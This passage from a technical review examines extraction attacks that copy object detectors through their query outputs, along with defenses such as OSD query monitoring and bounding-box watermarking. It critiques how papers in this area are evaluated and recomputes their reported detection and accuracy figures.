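With plain copying, the substitute for the VOC07 victim scored 28 points lower in mAP50 when the queries came from COCO instead of VOC07, although both datasets contain photographs of everyday objects. SODM's result casts doubt on Koda and Morikawa's conclusion that attackers without images from the victim's distribution are not a significant threat. Its substitute reached 93% of its victim's mAP50 using generated pictures, which are presumably less similar to VOC than COCO's photographs. But SODM used a different architecture and perhaps more images, and its substitute may have had a better starting point, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of image similarity.

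No detector paper measures the distance between the query dataset and the victim's. One way to do so would be to train a detector on human annotations of the query images and test it on the victim's test set. If it scored 0.45 there and 0.65 on test images from its own dataset, the 0.20 drop would come from the change of dataset, since the victim played no part in the training.

The usual test set also favors the victim. Li and colleagues score MEAOD's substitutes on nuImages, which the victim trained on, while most of the substitutes' images come from BDD100K. An attacker who plans to use the detector on roads like those in BDD100K would care more about results there, where the substitutes might come closer to the victim or even outperform it.

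#### Size of the test set

The VOC07 test set has 14,976 objects, or about 750 per category. TrafficSigns has 683, or about 46 per category, and rare signs must have fewer. If one of its 15 categories has five test objects, finding one more raises that category's recall by 20 percentage points. Since mAP weights all categories equally, that object could raise mAP by about 1.3 points.

A rough estimate of the uncertainty comes from treating detection as a series of independent successes and failures. For a recall $p$ measured on $n$ objects, the standard error is

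$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a recall of 0.5, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points for the 14,976 objects in VOC07, 1.1 for the 2,047 in CityPersons and 1.9 for the 683 in TrafficSigns. The true uncertainty is larger because objects in the same photograph are not independent. Some of this uncertainty cancels when two detectors are compared on the same photographs, because difficult photographs lower both scores.

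### Missing controls

Relative mAP gives the attack credit for everything the substitute can do, including what it could do before the first query. A fairer measure would subtract the score $B$ of the best detector that the attacker could have had without the victim:

$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{S-B}{V-B},$$

where $S$ and $V$ are the scores of the substitute and the victim. For SODM, $S$ is 0.716 and $V$ is 0.769. If a free detector trained on COCO scored 0.60 on the same VOC images, the attack closed 69% of the gap. If the free detector scored 0.70, the attack closed only 23%. Relative mAP is 93% in both cases. If $B$ is as high as $V$, the formula breaks down, but then the attacker has no reason to copy the victim.

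Only Koda and Morikawa trained detectors without the victim's answers, and only with YOLOv8n. They report that Faster R-CNN copies of the TrafficSigns victim reached an mAP50 of 69.75%, and conclude that the attacker had failed to replicate the victim. But a Faster R-CNN trained on human annotations of the same 692 images might have done equally badly, in which case the architecture or the shortage of images would explain the low score.

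Papers on classifiers are no better at reporting initial weights. Of the 47 that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, seven mention whether the victim started from pretrained weights and 18 mention it for the substitute. Of those 18, nine trained the substitute from scratch, seven used pretrained weights and two tried both.

Repeated runs are also rare. *MEAOD* and *SODM* give one figure per setting. Koda and Morikawa report averages over 30 substitutes for each of 18 watermark settings. The settings barely affect accuracy, so we can estimate how much single runs vary from the spread of these averages. The standard deviation of single runs is $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, times that of averages of 30. On VOC07 the averages have a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, which implies about 0.36 for single runs. The same calculation gives 0.55 for TrafficSigns and 0.53 for the COCO subset.

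Two single runs of the same method could then easily differ by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and occasionally by 1.5. If MEAOD's detectors vary about as much, its lead of 5.8 points over random choice on COCO is too large to be chance, but the 0.5 points that label repair added to the full attack on nuImages could be. MEAOD's results probably vary more than this, because a different seed also changes which images the attack selects.

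### A score for agreement

None of the figures in the main table measures agreement, which for detectors requires matching the boxes first. Koda and Morikawa did this to check for their watermark, counting two boxes as the same object if they had the same category and their IoU exceeded a set threshold. One more step can turn their rule into a general agreement score.

For each test image $x$, let $V(x)$ be the set of boxes from the victim and $S(x)$ the set from the substitute. A box from one set may form a pair with a box from the other if they have the same category and an IoU of at least $\tau$. Each box may belong to only one pair, and $M_\tau(x)$ is the largest number of pairs possible. Agreement over all test images is

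$$A_\tau=\frac{2\sum_x M_\tau(x)}{\sum_x\big(|V(x)|+|S(x)|\big)}.$$

The score is 1 if every box has a partner and 0 if none has. Images in which neither detector finds anything don't affect the score, so adding such images can't inflate it.

Suppose a street photograph contains two cars, a pedestrian, a cyclist, a dog and a mailbox. The detectors know every category except mailboxes, and they return these boxes:

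| Object | Victim | Substitute | IoU of the two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | car | car | 0.90 |
| Second car | car | car | 0.60 |
| Pedestrian | person | person | 0.80 |
| Mailbox | person | no box | |
| Cyclist | no box | cyclist | |
| Dog | no box | no box | |

Each detector returns four boxes. At $\tau=0.5$, three pairs of boxes match, so agreement is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. At $\tau=0.75$, the boxes around the second car no longer match, and agreement falls to 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.5.

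If all the boxes around real objects are accurate enough to count as correct, the victim found three of the five objects and made one false detection. The substitute found four and made no false detections. It is the better detector on this image, but it would mislead someone who used it to learn where the victim fails.

The formula counts unmatched boxes on both sides so that extra boxes lower the score, as missed ones do. If the substitute also returned six stray boxes, it would still repeat three of the victim's four, or 75%, but agreement at $\tau=0.5$ would drop to 6 / 14, or 0.43.

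#### Choosing the confidence threshold

Agreement depends on how many boxes each detector returns, and therefore on its confidence threshold. If the victim returns four boxes and the substitute, with a very low threshold, returns 40, agreement can't exceed 8 / 44, or 0.18, even if all four of the victim's boxes have matches. This is less of a problem for mAP, which covers a range of thresholds.

The victim should keep the threshold that its clients get. The substitute's threshold could be set on separate images so that it returns about as many boxes as the victim on average, then kept fixed for the test. An attacker could do the same with stored answers from the victim, so this wouldn't give the substitute an unrealistic advantage.

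#### What counts as high agreement

An agreement score of 0.75 between a substitute and its victim is hard to interpret without the scores of two other detectors. The first is the benign model, trained on human annotations of the attacker's images. It shows how much agreement to expect without copying, since two competent detectors will both find a large car in the middle of the road. If the benign model agrees with the victim at 0.70, copying contributed little to the substitute's 0.75. The second is another victim, trained on the original victim's data with a different random seed. If the two victims agree at only 0.80, a substitute at 0.75 is about as close as anyone could expect.

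An attacker who wants to study the victim's weaknesses cares most about its mistakes, which averages over all boxes can hide. If the test images have human annotations, it is also easy to calculate the share of the victim's false detections that the substitute repeats and the share of the victim's missed objects that the substitute also misses. In the street photograph these are 0 of 1 and 1 of 2. The benign model is especially useful as a control for missed objects, because most detectors miss the same tiny, half-hidden ones.

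Researchers could also test the threat directly by making adversarial examples for the substitute and counting how many fool the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues call this transferability and warn that published values are not comparable. They found 12 classifier papers that measured it, but the limits on how much an image could be altered ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger alterations fool a model more easily. For detectors, researchers would also have to define "fool", since an altered image could make the detector lose a box, change a box's category or add a box where there is no object.

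### What a comparable report would state

Oliynyk and colleagues consider a comparison fair only if both attacks assume the same query data, outputs and knowledge of the architecture, which divides classifier attacks into 24 possible groups. Detector attacks rarely fall into the same group. Plain copying mostly uses images from the victim's own dataset and receives boxes and categories without confidence scores. MEAOD uses different photographs from the same domain and needs confidence scores. SODM and OD-Copycat are the closest match, since both query with generated pictures and train on hard labels. Without a common victim and test set, though, SODM's 93% and OD-Copycat's 83% don't show which attack is better.

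Similar query counts can also differ widely relative to the size of the victim's training set. SODM used 8,993 images, or 1.6 queries per image in its victim's training set, while MEAOD used 10,000 on nuImages, or 0.16 per training image.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracy and fidelity, giving the victim's accuracy, choosing baselines with the same assumptions and leaving a dataset's predefined test set unmodified. They don't include repeated runs among their recommendations. For detectors, a report that others could compare with their own would state:

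- the source of the query images, any overlap with the victim's training or test data, and how well a detector trained on human annotations of those images does on the victim's test set
- what the service returns for each object, and the victim's confidence threshold
- both architectures, the initial weights of both models and the data behind those weights
- every query, including those for discarded images, validation and finding the categories, together with the size of the victim's training set
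- the test images, the number of objects in each category, and any categories merged or small objects removed
- mAP50, mAP at IoU 0.75 and mAP50:95 for victim and substitute, with separate scores for each category and object size
- the same scores for a benign model and for the best free detector
- agreement between victim and substitute, and between victim and benign model
- the average and spread over several runs, ideally with more than one victim

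No published detector attack covers every item on the list. Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed accuracy scores, and Koda and Morikawa have the best controls. Agreement between victim and substitute would be the easiest item to add, because it requires no further training. Researchers who have kept both detectors can rerun them on the same test images and match the boxes.

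## Detecting the attack and marking stolen detectors

The owner of a detector can try to recognize an extraction attack while the queries are coming in, or to prove afterwards that someone else's detector is a copy. OSD (Object detector Steal Detection), by Li and colleagues, monitors each customer's queries and blocks suspected attackers. It comes from nearly the same group that built MEAOD. Bounding-box watermarking, by Koda and Morikawa, slightly changes some of the service's answers so that a detector trained on them carries a recognizable mark that can serve as evidence of copying.

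### How OSD spots a suspicious customer

Monitors for classifiers often look for unusual images. This works poorly for detectors because an attacker has to send ordinary images to get bounding boxes back. OSD instead checks how varied the images are. Li and colleagues reason that an attacker needs images with as many different features as possible, while an honest customer keeps sending images with the same common features.

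To measure variety, the owner first builds a map of what the victim has learned. The owner freezes the parameters of the victim's backbone and trains a small network on top of it with contrastive learning, which places similar images close together and spreads the rest evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Without contrastive learning, some regions of the map would be much more crowded than others.

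The owner then runs the victim's training data through this encoder. The first sample becomes an anchor, and each later one becomes an anchor only if it isn't too similar to any existing anchor. In the experiments, this produced about 20,000 anchors.

For each customer, OSD cuts the objects out of the submitted images, encodes them and marks every anchor that lies close to one of them. If $C_i$ is 1 for a marked anchor and 0 for an unmarked one, the coverage of $|A|$ anchors and its growth per query are

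$$\text{Cov}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_i C_i,\qquad v=\frac{\text{Cov}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of images the customer has sent. A customer whose $v$ exceeds a threshold becomes a suspect.

Suppose an attacker's first 1,000 images mark 3,000 of the 20,000 anchors. Coverage is then 0.15 and $v$ is 0.00015. A car park operator's first 1,000 images show much the same cars every day and mark only 200 anchors, so coverage is 0.01 and $v$ is 0.00001. The printed formula appears to have its two cases reversed, since it assigns 0 to an anchor that resembles a queried object and 1 otherwise. Taken literally, it would give the attacker a coverage of 0.85 and the operator 0.99, making the operator look more suspicious than the attacker.

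A single threshold for $v$ is also a problem because coverage can't exceed 1, so $v$ has to fall as queries add up. Li and colleagues don't discuss this. An attacker who has marked 12,000 anchors after 10,000 images has a $v$ of 0.00006, while a new customer whose first image shows four different objects may already have a $v$ of 0.0002. OSD avoids verdicts on a single image by waiting until it has collected a batch of objects, but a fair comparison would still need customers with the same number of queries. Li and colleagues publish neither the batch size nor the thresholds.

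### Confirming the suspicion

Some honest customers also send varied images, so OSD tests each suspect before blocking them. It shifts the corners of the boxes around large objects by small random amounts, up to a set fraction of the box's width and height. Many detectors handle large and small objects in separate parts of the network, so Li and colleagues expect the shifted boxes to damage the substitute mainly on large objects. If the attacker uses the substitute to choose the next images, those images should then contain fewer large objects.

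OSD compares the share of large objects before and after the change:

$$P=\frac{O'_l/O'}{O_l/O}.$$

$O$ is the number of objects before the change, $O_l$ is the number of large ones, and the primes mark the same counts afterwards. If large objects fall from 30% to 18% of the total, $P$ is 0.6. A customer who ignores the quality of the boxes might go from 30% to 29%, which gives 0.97. OSD blocks the customer if $P$ is below a threshold. It uses only the last fifth of the images sent during the test, because the substitute takes time to learn from the bad boxes.

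The confirmation step depends on the attacker choosing images based on the victim's answers. The experiments test only MEAOD and CloudLeak, which both work that way. An attack that uses a fixed set of images shouldn't respond to the answers at all. Leaving out such attacks is a serious gap in the evaluation, because choosing images at random achieved most of MEAOD's accuracy.

### How many attacks OSD catches

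Li and colleagues tested OSD on everyday photographs, driving scenes and aerial images, with four victim architectures for each. They compared two measures of similarity between objects, cosine similarity and IPCA*, which saves storage by first reducing the encoded objects to a few dimensions. Across these 24 combinations, accuracy ranged from 0.857 to 1.000 and the false positive rate from 0 to 0.15.

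Each figure comes from only eight simulated attacks and 20 simulated honest customers, so labelling everyone honest would give an accuracy of 20/28, or 0.714. The lowest accuracy, 0.857, means four errors. For a YOLOv3 victim on aerial images, with cosine similarity, the false positive rate was 0, so all four errors were attacks that OSD missed, half of the total.

The same method converts the published rates back into counts. The table gives their totals across all victims and tasks, and includes an ablation in which Li and colleagues left out the confirmation step.

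| Version of OSD | Attacks caught, of 96 | Honest customers accused, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 93 (97%) | 34 (14%) |
| With confirmation, cosine similarity | 80 (83%) | 17 (7%) |
| With confirmation, IPCA* | 82 (85%) | 10 (4%) |

As Li and colleagues conclude, confirmation lowers the false positive rate, from 14% to 4% with IPCA*. It also seems to clear about one attacker in nine, which they don't mention. Whether it is worth using depends on how much the owner minds losing honest customers.

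When OSD caught an attacker, the substitute had reached only about 7 to 14% of the victim's mAP50. On COCO, substitutes scored between 0.043 and 0.075. These scores exclude the attacks that OSD missed, and a blocked attacker keeps all the answers received before the block. Still, a detector with an mAP50 of 0.075 is useless, so a successful block comes early enough to prevent a usable copy.

Two defenses designed for classifiers did much worse on the same task. One checks for images unlike the victim's training data, and the other, HODA, measures how difficult the images are. Their accuracy ranged from 0.39 to 0.68, below the 0.714 from labeling every customer honest. In one test with a YOLOv5 victim on driving scenes, HODA flagged all eight attackers but also 15 of the 20 honest customers.

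The simulated honest customers may have made OSD's task too easy. Li and colleagues drew the customers' images from existing datasets, several of them narrow. Caltech-101 mostly shows one object per picture, and TuSimple shows highways, but MEAOD tends to select crowded images, which mark more anchors per query. OSD might therefore be responding partly to the number of objects in each image. LVIS, which reuses COCO's varied photographs, is a harder test, but Li and colleagues don't report false positives on it separately.

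Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how OSD works and adapted their queries to it. On everyday photographs and driving scenes, OSD caught 41 of 64 such attacks, compared with 56 of 64 ordinary attacks. (One printed accuracy, 0.853, is impossible with 28 traces, so this count treats it as 0.857.) With a Fast R-CNN victim on COCO, OSD caught only one of eight adaptive attacks. They describe the remaining protection as strong, which seems overstated for that victim.

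The OSD paper acknowledges that it could test only a narrow set of attacks, that OSD assumes each attacker uses a single account, and that the altered boxes make the service worse for honest users who come under suspicion. OSD's monitoring also made a run of 1,000 queries take between 10% and 23% longer and raised memory use by no more than 5%.

### Marking the copy through its boxes

Koda and Morikawa assume that the service can't tell attackers from other customers, so their watermark changes the answers everyone gets. For a small, secret group of similar objects, the service returns boxes that are slightly too large. A substitute trained on these answers learns to make the same error. The owner has thus planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only certain inputs trigger, in the thief's model.

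Earlier backdoors for detectors put a visible patch on the images, removed boxes or changed categories. Attackers already have clean versions of the images, so a patch does not work against them. Missing boxes and wrong categories would be easy to notice and would harm honest customers. A box enlarged by 5% in both width and height still surrounds the object, and its IoU with the original is 1 / (1.05 × 1.05), or 0.91.

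To choose the secret group, the owner cuts every annotated object out of the victim's training images and uses EfficientNet-B4, a public image classifier, to convert each one into a list of numbers. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm then groups objects whose lists lie within a small distance of one another. At first, this distance is so small that almost every object is on its own. The owner gradually increases it until the largest cluster contains the desired share of all objects, such as 2%. On VOC07, that is about 157 objects, most of them compact cars.

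When the service later detects an object, it computes the same description and checks whether the object is close to any member of the cluster. If so, it multiplies the width and height of the box by a factor $\delta$ and leaves the center unchanged.

Koda and Morikawa wanted a compact cluster because a substitute can more easily learn a rule about objects that look alike. In support of this, compact clusters did better than randomly chosen ones on VOC07 and TrafficSigns when 3% of objects had their boxes enlarged by 5%. Both kinds worked perfectly on the COCO subset.

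### The suspiciousness score

To check a suspected copy, the owner sends it images that contain both kinds of objects and compares its boxes with the victim's own unaltered ones. Only objects to which both detectors give the same category and sufficiently overlapping boxes count. For enlarged boxes, the inconsistency of an object $o$ is

$$d(o)=\frac{w_g}{w_f}\cdot\frac{h_g}{h_f},$$

where $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the box, $g$ is the suspected copy and $f$ is the victim. (If the watermark shrinks boxes, both fractions are turned upside down.) The suspiciousness score divides the average for the secret group $V$ by the average for all other objects $V^c$:

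$$S=\frac{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{o\in V}d(o)}{\frac{1}{|V^c|}\sum_{o\in V^c}d(o)}.$$

Here is an invented example with two compact cars from the secret group and two other objects:

| Object | Victim's box | Suspect's box | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First compact car | 100 × 60 | 105 × 63 | 1.103 |
| Second compact car | 200 × 100 | 206 × 104 | 1.071 |
| Dog | 100 × 100 | 101 × 98 | 0.990 |
| Person | 50 × 150 | 51 × 150 | 1.020 |

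The cars average 1.087 and the other objects 1.005, so the score is about 1.08. An unrelated detector should score around 1. Dividing by the other objects' average helps avoid wrongly flagging a detector that draws all its boxes a little large, since that raises both averages.

### How well the score separates copies from other detectors

For each setting, Koda and Morikawa computed the score for 30 watermarked substitutes and 30 benign models. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen substitute scores higher than a randomly chosen benign model. An AUROC of 100% means that every substitute scores higher than every benign model, and 50% is what guessing would give.

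The table gives the AUROC in percent for enlarged boxes in the published version. In the column "no change", the attacker received the victim's unaltered answers.

| Dataset | Share of objects | No change | 5% larger | 10% larger | 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | 1% | 30.56 | 43.44 | 51.67 | 66.67 |
| VOC07 | 2% | 7.78 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VOC07 | 3% | 30.56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TrafficSigns | 1% | 12.11 | 20.11 | 52.11 | 95.11 |
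| TrafficSigns | 2% | 35.78 | 71.78 | 94.56 | 100 |
| TrafficSigns | 3% | 38.11 | 90.89 | 99.89 | 100 |
| COCO subset | 1% | 12.89 | 54.22 | 98.11 | 100 |
| COCO subset | 2% | 6.78 | 94.67 | 100 | 100 |
| COCO subset | 3% | 86.44 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On VOC07, enlarging 2% of the boxes by 5% was enough for perfect separation. Enlarging only 1% of the boxes gave just 66.67%, even when they were made 20% larger. Koda and Morikawa think the objects in that smaller cluster were too coarse to share recognizable features.

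TrafficSigns needed a stronger watermark, probably because the attacker had so few images. Those images contain 768 annotated objects, so enlarging 2% of the boxes changes only about 15, compared with about 140 on VOC07.

The watermark also passed to substitutes with other architectures. With 2% of the boxes enlarged by 20%, the AUROC for RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, was 100% on all three datasets. For Faster R-CNN, it was 100% on two datasets and 92.89% on TrafficSigns.

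### Habits that copies inherit without a watermark

If substitutes and benign models draw their boxes alike, the values in the column without any change should be close to 50%. They range from 6.78% to 86.44%, apparently because the substitutes learned a tendency in how the victim draws boxes.

Suppose the victim draws boxes around cyclists 5% wider and 5% taller than annotators do. A substitute learns this from the victim's answers, so its boxes match the victim's and $d$ is about 1. A benign model learns from human annotations and draws smaller boxes, so its $d$ is about 0.91. The substitute scores higher even without a watermark. If the victim draws those boxes smaller than annotators do, the order reverses and the AUROC falls below 50%. An AUROC of 6.78% separates substitutes from benign models almost as well as one of 93%, but in the opposite direction.

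In eight of the nine rows, the inherited tendency works against a watermark that enlarges boxes, which helps explain why the weakest settings on TrafficSigns stayed below 50%. The tendency also makes shrinking look more effective than it is. With 1% of the boxes on TrafficSigns made 5% smaller, the AUROC was 94.11%, but inverting the fractions roughly reverses the ranking, so unaltered answers would already give about 88%.

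An owner could use these tendencies by choosing a cluster where the victim's tendency is in the same direction as the watermark. A mark that needs no changes would be even better for honest customers, but the owner couldn't choose it in advance, and another detector might have the same tendency by chance.

### Attempts to remove the mark

Koda and Morikawa couldn't remove the watermark without damaging the substitute's ability to detect objects. They tried pruning, which sets a network's smallest parameters to zero, and fine-tuning on the human-annotated tenth of the attacker's data. They also tried attention distillation, which trains the marked substitute to imitate the inner layers of a fine-tuned one.

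Koda and Morikawa also considered an attacker who could restore 80% of the altered boxes before training. With 3% of boxes enlarged by 5%, the AUROC fell from 100% to 72.11% on VOC07 and from 90.89% to 41.11% on TrafficSigns. On the COCO subset it stayed at 99.56%. They consider such an attacker unlikely because detectors also disagree with human annotations on many ordinary objects, so the altered boxes don't stand out.

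When the attacker queried the VOC07 victim with COCO images, the results depended on the cluster. The owner enlarged boxes by 10%, aiming to affect 1%, 3% or 5% of objects, but only 0.60%, 0.63% and 2.72% of boxes were affected because COCO contains fewer objects of the chosen kinds. The AUROC was 4% for the first cluster and 100% for the other two. The number of enlarged boxes can't explain the difference between the first two clusters, because almost the same share was affected in both. Inherited behaviour might explain it, since an AUROC of 4% means that nearly all the substitutes scored lower than the benign models.

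### MEAOD's claim that watermarks fail

In *MEAOD*, Li and colleagues argue that watermarks and fingerprints are ineffective against their attack because the substitute trains on real images with an ordinary training objective, so it can't learn enough about the victim's particular decision boundary. They didn't test this.

Koda and Morikawa's results contradict the claim when the watermark is in the victim's answers. Their substitutes were also trained on real images with the ordinary objective, and they learned the enlarged boxes because those were the labels. MEAOD might weaken the watermark a little by discarding low-confidence boxes and adding its own, but it doesn't correct the size of the boxes the victim returned.

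The claim holds up better for watermarks inside the victim itself. The owner trains the victim to give a secret answer to unusual trigger images. An attacker who never sends a trigger image never receives the secret answer, so the copy has no example to learn it from. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested this on classifiers, including ordinary neural networks. The copies agreed closely with their victims on normal images but matched them on trigger images no better than chance.

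A fingerprint leaves the victim unchanged. The owner looks for images to which the victim and its descendants respond distinctively. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a fingerprint in *UniReFP* that also works on detectors. They make small changes to ordinary images, in groups of ten, until a classifier built on the victim's backbone assigns the same categories to the whole group, while unrelated classifiers assign different ones. If a suspected detector also assigns consistent categories within each group, it is probably a descendant.

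They tried it on Faster R-CNN detectors for three datasets:

| What the thief did | Pet photographs | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the stolen model | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Trained a new model on its outputs | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The figures are again the probability that a stolen model scores higher than an independent one, so 0.5 is chance. The fingerprint works well when the thief has the original file but is much less reliable on a copy trained from the model's outputs. Geng and colleagues' thief could also match the model's full output distribution, which a client of a prediction service doesn't see. Geng and colleagues call defending against this kind of copying an open challenge.

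Other watermarks for vision models also protect against copying of the model file more than against extraction through queries. *A Black-Box Watermarking Modulation for Object Detection Models* tested how well its watermark survives fine-tuning. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write a mark directly into a few of a model's parameters and can prove an upper limit on how often the mark responds to images without the trigger. A substitute trained through queries has its own parameters, so such a mark doesn't pass to it directly.

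As a defense, *MEAOD* suggests randomly giving some confident detections a low confidence score, so that an attacker who filters out doubtful boxes would lose correct ones. Li and colleagues admit that this may also affect regular users, many of whom apply a confidence threshold themselves. The defense would not work against an attacker who keeps every box and ignores the scores.

### The cost to honest customers

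The watermark affects every customer whose images contain the chosen objects. A box that is 5% too large makes no difference when counting cars, but it causes a consistent error when measuring them. A system that estimates distance from the width of a car would place a compact car 40 meters away at about 38 meters. An owner could choose a cluster for which size matters little, but would have to know what customers use the boxes for. Koda and Morikawa find that the enlarged boxes hardly change the mAP50 of substitutes, but they don't measure the effect on customers.

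OSD leaves results unchanged for most customers and randomly shifts the boxes it returns to suspected attackers. Based on the ablation, about one honest customer in seven would also receive shifted boxes for a while. The service can't warn these customers without also warning attackers.

Blocking honest customers is a more serious problem. Suppose a service has 10,000 customers, ten of whom are attackers. At the rates for OSD with IPCA*, the service would block eight or nine attackers and about 400 honest customers, so only about 2% of the blocked accounts would belong to attackers. The owner would need to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate an account, not to close it. *T2S* (2026), a paper on watermarks that survive extraction, states more generally that recognizing malicious users by their queries is hard in practice.

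### When a high score isn't proof

A perfect AUROC for a watermark means that some threshold would have separated the 30 substitutes from the 30 benign models, but an owner with one suspected detector has to choose the threshold before testing it. Even if none of the 30 benign models exceeds that threshold, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

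The benign models for each dataset differed only in their random seeds, so they were also very similar to one another. An independent company would have trained its detector on different images, labeled by different annotators. If those annotators drew loose boxes around small cars, the detector would do the same and might look like a copy.

To rule out coincidence, the owner could compute the score for many other clusters of the same size. If the suspected detector draws boxes 8% too large around compact cars but is equally far off for vans, bicycles and chairs, the result for compact cars is little evidence of copying. Coincidence is much less likely if only the secret cluster stands out. The owner should also deposit a description of the cluster with a third party before the service opens, so that a rival can't object that the owner searched for an unusual cluster after seeing the suspected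 detector's boxes.

Even a convincing result from an ownership check comes after the theft. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classes both query monitoring and ownership checks as defenses that supply evidence but don't directly prevent extraction, though OSD can stop an attack if the owner acts on the alarm. The ownership check also requires access to the suspected detector. Koda and Morikawa assume that the thief offers the copy as a public service, but an owner could not test a copy that runs inside a factory.

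### Defenses against generated images

Neither OSD nor bounding-box watermarking has been tested against an attacker who uses generated pictures. The outcome for OSD is hard to predict. A generated picture often shows one large object, so each query might mark few anchors and look harmless. But an attacker who generates pictures of every category in many settings could cover the feature space quickly.

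Li and colleagues expect the confirmation step to work if the attacker trains a generator against the victim, because bad boxes should make the generator worse at producing large objects. SODM doesn't train its generator, so this reasoning doesn't apply. OD-Copycat, Leao's attack, uses the victim's outputs to guide generation, but a picture with a shifted box would still pass its filter.

*Model-Guardian* (2025) describes a defense for classifiers under attack by generated images. It detects suspicious queries and returns deceptive predictions to disrupt the copy's training. Such monitoring is risky when the pictures are realistic. Oliynyk and colleagues, whose queries include pictures from a diffusion model, argue that a monitor usually shouldn't flag images that resemble the victim's problem domain, because honest clients send such images too.

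A watermark doesn't require the victim to recognize the attacker, but the generated pictures must contain enough of the chosen objects. If the secret group is compact cars and Stable Diffusion mostly draws sports cars, few boxes will change. Koda and Morikawa suggest altering a fixed share of all answers for attackers whose images differ from the victim's. Generating pictures with SODM's prompts and counting how many objects fall into the VOC07 cluster would show whether this is needed, without any training.
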